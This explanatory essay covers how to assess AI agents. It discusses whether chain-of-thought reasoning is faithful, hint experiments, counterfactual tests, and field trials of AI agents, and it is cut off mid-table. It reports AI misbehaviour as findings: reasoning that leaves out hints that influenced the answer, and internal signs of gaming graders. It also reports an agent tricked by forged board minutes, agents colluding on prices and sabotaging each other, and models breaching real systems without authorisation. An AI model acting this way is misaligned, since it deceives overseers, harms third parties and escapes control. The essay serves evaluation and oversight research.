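Reading what an agent wrote before it acted, called its "chain of thought" or CoT, takes a minute, while diagnosing the agent from its behaviour takes hundreds of reruns. Assessors are therefore tempted to accept the text as the explanation, and researchers do this too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that of 1,000 papers that used written reasoning to build a model or dataset, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

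Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the choice. Suppose the agent in the coffee machine dispute refuses the refund and writes that the photographs are too blurred to show a crack. This reason is plausible if it convinces a reader, correct if the photographs really are too blurred, and faithful only if the blur led to the refusal. If the seller's insistent note would have made the agent refuse the refund even with sharp photographs, the stated reason can be plausible and correct but is unfaithful.

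Reasoning can also be faithful but wrong. For example, an agent might miscount 26 days as 36 and refuse a request because it concludes that the deadline has passed. If its written reasoning includes the miscount, someone can see what caused the bad decision and fix it.

### Planting a hint

No one can tell from the text alone what caused a choice, so researchers introduce a cause themselves and check whether the text mentions it. The usual experiment has four steps:

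1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer differently when asked again. *CRoS* (2026) limits this by using open-ended questions that the model gets right without a hint, and hints that point to wrong answers.

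The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that criticizes the conclusions people draw from the paper, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, such as a set of worked examples in which the right answer always came in the same position. The feature changed the model's answer, but the reasoning never mentioned it.

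Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to newer models trained to reason at length. It used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, and also training exercises in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, a round figure across several models and kinds of hint.

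The newest results come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 difficult science questions that it could answer at least half the time. The hint was a wrong answer in some made-up data attached to the question. They measured silent influence like this:

Δ = (share of questions on which the model gives the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint) − (share on which it gives that answer with no hint)

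Δ was positive for every model, ranging from 0.03 for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints didn't predict how often it failed to acknowledge them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but acknowledged them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and acknowledged the fewest. So an agent that resists most irrelevant influences may still fail to acknowledge the ones that affect its choices.

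Training also affects how well written reasoning explains a choice. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3 that its developers had published from successive stages of training. After the first stage of post-training, the reasoning left out the hint in about 43% of the cases in which the model followed it. In a typical case, the model wrote that its own calculation gave C and that it would go with B, "but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, the figure was 57%, and the model tended to reason toward the hinted answer as if it had found it independently. It also followed fewer hints, so an update can improve an agent's decisions while making its stated reasons less informative.

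### Influences on ordinary decisions

Many irrelevant details could sway an agent that decides refunds, even though nobody tells it the answer. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested seven models from 2025 on everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They added a passing remark against the option the model had preferred, for example that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. The models switched in 31% to 53% of cases. A model judge that was told which remark to look for found the remark's influence in the reasoning for only 16% of the switches.

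The models also rated essays, job candidates, creative writing and the urgency of patients' cases. Details such as a patient's comment that Mercury was in retrograde shifted the ratings, and the judge detected 57% of these influences.

Duzan and Stickland then told the models to concentrate on practical factors or the substance of the case, as a careful company might. In the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5%, although the models switched almost as often as before. In medical triage, it fell from 42% to 5%. Part of the drop in the rating tasks came from reasoning that mentioned the detail and dismissed it, even though the rating still shifted. If a clinic tells its agent to ignore irrelevant remarks, the agent's reasoning may show less sign of their influence without its rankings becoming any fairer.

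(For the Claude models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text. A company using those models would have the same problem.)

Agents also get much of their information from tools, and this seems to make matters worse. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models the same text about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. They calculated:

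unstated influence = f × (1 − v)

Unstated influence is f × (1 − v), where f is the share of answers that follow the preference and v is the share of those answers in which the reasoning states a decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states that decision in 60% of them, unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Unstated influence was higher for tool results on all 15 models, by 0.03 to 0.21.

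Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna try to spot the answers that followed a preference, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting the model read the reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02 when the preference came in the user's message. There was no clear improvement when the preference came through a tool, which is how the refund agent receives the seller's note and the courier's record.

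### Stating the right rule and choosing otherwise

Sound reasoning can also have little effect on the choice. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, showed this with a simple game. An agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

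A standard rule for this scores each button by its average payoff plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent presses that button more. In one version the bonus is √(1/n), where n is the number of presses. A red button that has averaged 1.13 over three presses scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, and a green one that has averaged 0.54 over four presses scores 1.04. An untried button has an infinite score, so the agent should try every button once before it relies on the averages.

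Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small Google model from 2024, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) An assessor who read only the calculations would have thought the agent was playing well.

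The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, rewarding reasoning and actions that led to higher payoffs. Both models came closer to the best possible total. The 2B version tried 12% more of the buttons, though it still explored too little. When the prompt contained few repetitions, the share of its choices that copied the most frequent button in the prompt fell from 70% to 35%. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they report the 87% and 21% figures only for the 27B model, so it is unclear by how much.

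A much simpler change, making the agent try every button once at the start, brought the 27B model's results close to those of the standard rule.

These models are old, and the gap may be much smaller in current ones. The fault is also easy to catch, because the marketplace could have its agent record in a fixed format the decision its reasoning supports, and have the harness stop any action that doesn't match.

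### When the model needs to write things down

Hint experiments mostly use influences that a model can act on without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025) that this makes the experiments a poor guide to more complicated behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues explain that the argument separates two functions of written reasoning. One is to justify an answer the model has already chosen, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have chosen. The other is to work out something the model can't work out in a single pass through its network. The model then has to write down the steps, so a reader can see them.

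Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models by making the hint hard to work out. In the version that Dhoot and colleagues used, letters stand for numbers starting from A = 0, and the hint is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted answer is C.

With harder hints like this, silent influence fell almost to zero for most of the 11 models, and from 0.38 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but nearly always showed its working. The result has two weaknesses. A model might ignore a hard hint because it can't solve it, or because it is less willing to use a hint that it has to spell out. Difficulty also depends on the model. Most models had to write out the multiplication of large numbers but Opus 4.8 hardly needed to, so more capable models may need to reveal less.

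METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the same idea with 131 clues and with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve unaided. In 21,272 runs, the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs.

Under METR's generous definition, a model's reasoning counts as faithful if its steps are visible, even if the model says that the sum it works through came to it in a dream. When METR required the models to admit that they had used a clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

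METR also used a model as a judge to detect clue use without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest ones. But if only 10 decisions in 1,000 involved a hidden influence, such a judge would flag about 48, of which 38 would be false alarms. Its task was also easier than checking refund decisions, because a problem suddenly solved without the necessary working is easier to spot than a slightly harsher reading of some photographs.

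Duzan and Stickland's results suggest that the protection is only partial in ordinary decisions. They replaced the remark about the airline with facts scattered through the prompt, so a model had to connect several companies to link the airline to a fine for withholding overtime pay. The judge's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, so it still missed about half the switches.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint that influenced the answer may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text leaves out some of what influenced an answer. They tested three small models and counted how often at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

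The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an assessor much. A model that mentions a hint 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87^16), but the assessor normally has only one text. If that text leaves out the seller's threat, it is misleading even if the rest is accurate.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity is the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise patterns in those numbers. For example, *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains a probe to detect whether a hint determined the model's answer, using the activity just before the model answers.

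Internal activity can reveal what the text leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one case. In programming exercises where the model was at high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained internal signs that it was treating the task as graded, according to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The model almost never wrote this down. In real use, the share with such signs was about 3%.

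Companies that rent a closed model have no access to its internal activity, so they can't run such tests themselves and have to rely on the developer's reports. A probe needs examples to learn from, so it is best at finding influences that someone already suspects. Even a clear signal shows only that the information is present in the network, and it takes a further experiment to show that the information affected the decision.

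### Where the two sides agree

Some of the researchers behind these apparently opposed results co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They include Joe Benton and Vlad Mikulik, who worked on Anthropic's hint study, and Scott Emmons. The paper's subtitle describes written reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

Both sides accept that models leave out simple influences, and that reading the reasoning can still catch problems. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions. There is also wide agreement that training could undermine this, because a model penalised for incriminating reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. OpenAI finds that current models are bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning, even when they know that someone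 is monitoring it.

For an assessor, an admission is therefore much stronger evidence than an omission. If an agent writes that it is refusing a refund to avoid losing a seller, someone should investigate. If its reasoning doesn't mention the seller, that is very weak evidence that the seller had no effect on the decision.

### Changing one fact

A stated reason implies a prediction that an assessor can test. If blurred photographs caused the refusal, sharp ones should change the decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which an assessor changes a factor presented as decisive in the reasoning, runs the model again, and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead looks for details that affect loan, hiring and university admission decisions but never appear in the reasoning.

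Suppose the marketplace suspects that its refund agent favours sellers who threaten to leave. Its policy says nothing about this, so a threat should make no difference. The marketplace takes 200 old disputes and makes a second copy of each, identical except for one extra sentence in the seller's note: "I am thinking of moving my shop elsewhere." The sentence has to reach the agent through the same tool as a real note. The agent then decides all 400 cases, with these results (all the counts in this example are invented):

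| | With threat: refund | With threat: refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without threat: refund | 118 | 22 | 140 |
| Without threat: refusal | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The threat lowers the refund rate from 70% to 61%. If it had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 1,900 tries. This is McNemar's test, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* also uses. A marketplace that tests 20 different details should require stronger evidence for each, because the usual threshold of one in 20 would produce about one false alarm on average.

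Next, two people read the agent's reasoning in the 22 cases that turned into refusals. The agent gives the threat as a reason in five of them. Some of the 22 changes probably happened by chance, so the marketplace also runs the 200 original cases a second time, unchanged. Four refunds become refusals and four refusals become refunds, which suggests that the threat caused about 18 of the 22 refusals. Even if those 18 include all five cases where the agent mentions the threat as a reason, its reasoning leaves the threat out in the other 13, or 72%.

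The reasons that replaced it are also informative. Suppose 11 of the 17 texts say the photographs are unclear, even though the agent had accepted the same photographs when the seller made no threat.

The marketplace can now test whether the blurred photographs caused the refusals. It finds 50 refusals in which the agent called blurred photographs decisive and the policy gives no other ground for refusing, then reruns those cases with sharp photographs. If the agent now pays in 46 of them, the stated reason was probably real, but if it pays in only 15, something else caused most of the refusals. The test has to exclude cases with a second valid ground, because the agent could still refuse them on that ground even if its first explanation had been accurate.

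| After one fact changes | The reasoning cites that fact | The reasoning doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The decisions change | The stated reason is probably real | The fact has an influence that the text leaves out |
| The decisions stay the same | The stated reason probably wasn't decisive | The test found no sign of influence |

In this invented example, telling the agent to ignore threats might only remove the five admissions. The marketplace could instead have the harness pass on only the seller's factual claims about the machine. The marketplace would then repeat the test with threats worded in several ways and judge the change by the refund rate, not by what the agent writes.

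## Trials with real people and real consequences

An agent can re-decide 200 old disputes without anyone replying to it. But a live customer may misread the agent's question, photograph the wrong side of the machine, or give up and go to her bank. Test builders often have a language model play the customer and assume that it behaves enough like a person. That assumption did not hold when a large medical study tested it.

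### Real and simulated patients

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to imagine having a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice.

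The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the scenarios directly, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

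| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | Clearly more often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If 34% of the people with a model named one, about 48% of the control group would have.

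The transcripts show how the models' knowledge failed to reach people. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 39% were right, so people could barely pick out the good suggestions. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

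The two usual tests, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real ones and varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best response either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

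The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. The participants were also not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it either more or less carefully. Bean and colleagues show that a good score with simulated patients is weak evidence of how a model would do with real ones, though they don't show how well a current model would do.

This affects the clinic's plan to test its agent on 300 invented urgent messages. If nurses write the messages, they will probably mention every symptom that matters. The clinic could instead have members of the public read a scenario and write the message they would send.

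### Sixty-nine people and four markets

In the medical study, the participants' answers had no consequences. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people got or gave up real belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial, a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each employee received $100 and an agent to spend it.

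Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals over the office messaging system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

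Three other markets ran in parallel with the same people and goods, but their deals never took effect. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants completed a survey before learning which market was real and how the markets differed.

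The models were assigned at random, so any systematic difference between the two groups' results should come from the model. Many people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same goods and instructions. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
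|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

A difference of about $2.50 is roughly an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In the real market, 69 people made 186 deals with two parties each, so each person took part in about 5.4 deals on average. At that rate, the worse prices alone would cost someone about $14. In one case, the same buyer got a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

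These figures measure the advantage of having a better agent than other people. Much of that advantage comes at the other party's expense, as happened to the weaker parties in the six-party game, so if everyone used Opus, they would not all earn an extra $2.68 per sale. Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising deals, in which case the price estimates would overstate how much better they bargained.

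Participants in the trial chose their own bargaining instructions instead of being randomly assigned them, which makes the effect of those instructions hard to isolate. Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no clear effect. These sellers may also have differed from the others in other ways that no one measured.

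### Why the survey missed the loss

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. A company that relied on this survey would have concluded that the two models served people equally well.

The main problem is that people can't see when another agent would have got them a better deal. Someone who receives $38 for a broken bike will probably compare that with her asking price, or with keeping the bike in the garage for another year. She can't learn from the sale that another agent would have got $65.

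The fairness scale also has a weakness, because opposite errors cancel out in the average. If half the deals were very unfair to the seller and half very unfair to the buyer, the average would still be 4. Haiku tended to sell for too little and pay too much, so its mistakes could have pulled the average in both directions.

Participants also compared what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets side by side and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, which is plausible, but 28 people are too few to establish it. Even if two thirds of all such people would prefer the Opus result, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference less than 40% of the time.

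Real customers would have even less information to judge by, since they would see only one result. The survey is still useful for measuring whether people like the agent, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. A company should know this, but it shouldn't treat it as evidence that the agent gets customers good deals.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, using money from their employer. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. All the agents came from one company, and neither model is current. No one had much reason to cheat, so a market of strangers could produce larger losses. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to other markets, but people elsewhere will have the same difficulty noticing a bad deal.

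### What the agents did not know

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent may have negotiated well, but no one had told it what he owned.

Project Swap, in September 2026, measured how well agents knew their owners' taste in books. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's idea of the person's taste.

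The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Even so, the agents' incomplete knowledge of their owners limited the market's results more than bad trading did.

Suppose an agent mistakenly ranks crime novels above history for an owner who prefers history. If it trades away a history of Rome for a detective story, she ends up with a book she likes less, even though the trade is an improvement by the agent's ranking. Negotiating harder would only get her the wrong book more often, so the agent would help her more by asking another question in the interview.

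Anthropic also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story, adds that agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted a book their owner wanted less so that everyone would get one. Colleagues at a book swap may want that, but a food company would not want its purchasing agent to be generous to suppliers at its expense.

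The company can use the ranking test before it contacts any supplier. The production manager and the buyer rank ten possible contracts together, and the agent ranks the same ten after reading its briefing. If the agent ranks the cheapest contract first and they rank it seventh because the deliveries are unreliable, the briefing needs to be revised.

### Experts who follow the agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested how independently experts make decisions when they work with an agent. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At a point where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

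Chance determined which option the agent favoured, so the 86% agreement, far above what chance would produce, shows that the agent influenced the analysts. Without random assignment, they and the agent might have agreed because they recognised the same better option. The result doesn't show that the analysts chose badly, since the options were all defensible.

In a trial of the refund agent, an employee's approval of a decision is therefore poor evidence that the decision was right. The reviewer should decide the case before seeing the agent's decision.

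### Shops that gave away their stock

Some customers in Anthropic's trials of agent-run shops wanted to see what they could get away with, whereas the volunteers in Project Deal had wanted the market to work. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), an agent called Claudius first ran a vending business in Anthropic's office. It ordered tungsten cubes, invented details about the business and promised to appear in person wearing a blazer and a red tie.

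Anthropic then moved the experiment to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius by text message. They twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by giving it forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of the AI agent supervising it. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away. It ended more than $1,000 in debt.

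The forged minutes are the more instructive case. A shopkeeper should ask who sent such a document and what they would gain from it. The agent read the minutes correctly but didn't recognize them as a customer's attempt to get free goods. The seller's note in the coffee machine dispute calls for similar but milder suspicion. The second layer of control also failed, because Claudius accepted a customer's evidence about whether its supervisor was still in charge.

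A simulated customer with a script about returning a water bottle would never have tried this. Journalists looking for a story are more inventive and persistent than most shoppers, so the trial is very weak evidence of how often a real shop would lose its stock. But tricks spread quickly, and in a marketplace with thousands of customers, only one has to find a trick that works and post it online.

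Researchers can look for such weaknesses more deliberately. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira, David Bau and colleagues let twenty AI researchers interact for two weeks with agents that had their own email accounts, files and lasting memory. The interactions were sometimes friendly and sometimes hostile. An exploratory exercise like this is good for finding kinds of failure that no one had thought to test for, but not for measuring how common they are.

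### Agents among other agents

Some failures appear only when several agents share an environment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments with such groups. No outside customers took part, but the results matter to any organisation that plans to run many copies of an agent or to use one in a market with many other agents.

In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, and every group's game was bad. Agents using Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared program, but few were in the final version because many conflicted with each other. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by avoiding files that other agents were working on, so they collaborated little. Only the Sonnet 5 agents got a high share of their changes accepted while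 actually working together.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time, a problem that a test with one agent would not reveal. Of 30 agents that started together, 18 gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could run only a few jobs, and each agent repeatedly asked the system to accept its own jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

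Similar agents can also weaken competition. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. The food company might therefore get worse quotes if its suppliers all start using similar agents.

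The agents also had trouble deciding whom to believe. In one task, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Another task required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know the same two points in favour of supplier A, and each knows a different point in favour of supplier B. Each agent therefore starts with more reasons to choose A, although the group as a whole has four reasons for B and only two for A. They will choose wrongly unless they share the points that only one of them knows.

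Groups of four Mythos 5 agents got problems of this kind right about 85% of the time. Groups using other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the facts known to every agent favored the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Splitting the coffee machine dispute between a "courier agent" and a "seller agent" could therefore make the decision worse.

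The most dramatic failures came from conflicting instructions. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. All three noticed the others' interference, but soon wrongly assumed it was deliberate and began to sabotage each other's work.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not always quicker to cooperate, since some Mythos-class agents used their greater skill to lock out their rivals before reaching a truce.

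### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In 2026 the opposite problem, agents mistaking real systems for part of a test, did more damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests built by an outside company. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

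The models found evidence that the systems were real but discounted it. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one older model continued even after it suspected its target was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

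In Endsley's terms, most of this is a failure of comprehension. The models had the relevant facts but interpreted them to fit the story in their instructions. The model that continued despite its suspicion also made a bad decision, because doubt alone was enough reason to stop.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that the system is real, G the gain from finishing the exercise if it is simulated, and H the harm done if it is not. Continuing is worthwhile only if:

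(1 − p) × G > p × H

If H is 100 times G, the agent should stop once p exceeds about 1%. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds evidence that is 50 times more likely in a real system. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:999 to 50:999, so p is now about 5%. The agent should therefore stop and ask, even though it can correctly conclude that it is probably in a simulation.

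Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who ran the test only five times would have had about a 31% chance of never seeing this behaviour.

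In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its released models. A refund agent is unlikely to break into anything, but it could make a similar mistake, such as sending real payments through a tool it believes is a test copy. An agent's tools may still reach real systems even if it has been told that it is in a simulation, so before a rehearsal, a programmer should confirm that the tools cannot reach the real payment system.

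Complete records are also essential, because problems can stay hidden for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so the company didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

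### Designing a trial

The marketplace might begin its own trial with disputes over items worth less than $50. It receives about 100 of these a week and assigns each one at random to the agent or an employee. It counts each dispute in the group it was first assigned to, even if the agent hands it over to a person. Otherwise the agent could improve its results by handing over every case it was likely to get wrong.

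Individual disputes are sometimes the wrong thing to randomise. If customers tell each other that the agent pays readily, more of them will make claims, and some of those claims will go to employees. The agent's leniency would then make the employees' results worse too. The marketplace could reduce this effect by assigning each seller or region entirely to one group, but it would need a longer trial, because disputes within a region tend to resemble each other.

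The food company could assign 200 of its 400 suppliers to the agent and send the other 200 the letter asking for 3% off. If discounts typically vary by about two percentage points between suppliers, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of:

√(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2 percentage points

If the agent's true advantage over the letter is half a point, a trial of this size has about a 70% chance of detecting it. A trial with 20 suppliers in each group would usually miss it. The company should also record late deliveries for the next six months.

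**Outcomes.** The marketplace should choose its main measure in advance, so that it can't pick the one that makes the agent look best. Two experienced employees could review decisions from both groups without knowing who made them. The marketplace should also count payments that customers later dispute through their banks, and report satisfaction separately. Bean and colleagues published their plan before collecting data, and say that they added the model-only tests afterwards.

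Dropouts can also bias the results. In the medical study, 101 participants left after reaching the main task, but similar numbers left each group: 26, 30 and 25 with the three models, and 20 in the control group. If customers abandoned conversations with the refund agent twice as often as conversations with employees, the results from those who stayed would make the agent look better than it is.

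The trial should stop at once if even one forged document gets a payment through, or if the agent discloses another customer's address even once. For ordinary mistakes, a numerical rule is better than a manager's impression. For example, if employees get 5% of disputes wrong and reviewers check all 50 of the agent's decisions each week, the trial could stop in any week with seven or more mistakes.

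If the agent is as good as the employees, the rule will stop the trial by chance in about 1% of weeks, or in about 5% of four-week trials. If the agent gets 20% wrong, the rule has about a 90% chance of stopping the trial in the first week. The marketplace should complete the planned four weeks before deciding that the agent is good enough, because a lucky first week is quite common.

Things will still go wrong with the plan. A technical fault forced Bean and colleagues to replace 98 participants. They changed their target from 300 people per group, with two answers each, to 600 answers per group, and reported the change. The marketplace should likewise report any changes it makes to its plan if its courier's database fails for three days.

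**Stakes.** With 50 disputes a week and a limit of $50 each, the agent can pay out at most $2,500 a week if the harness enforces the limit. Project Deal kept its stakes low by running four markets and carrying out the deals from only one. Similarly, the clinic could have its agent rank a month of messages while the nurse keeps reading them in order of arrival, without seeing the ranking. This trial can't show how patients would respond to the agent's questions, but no patient would wait longer because of it.

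Unlike Anthropic's employees and the medical participants, suppliers and customers will not have volunteered, so they should at least know that they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person.

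## Deciding how much authority the agent gets

After the marketplace has tested its refund agent and run a trial, it still has to decide what the agent may do without asking. A success rate of 90% could be plenty for an agent that drafts replies but far too low for one that pays out money, because the money from a bad payment has already left the account, whereas a bad draft can still be discarded.

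### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures capture this difference. Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in one run. If the runs are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a single run, both equal p. With more runs they move apart, because each extra run is another chance to succeed once and another chance to spoil a perfect record. If p is 0.9, pass@8 is over 99.99% but pass^8 is only 43%.

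pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a good attempt and throw the others away, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. An agent that issues refunds gets no free retries.

An average over many tasks can conceal very different patterns:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
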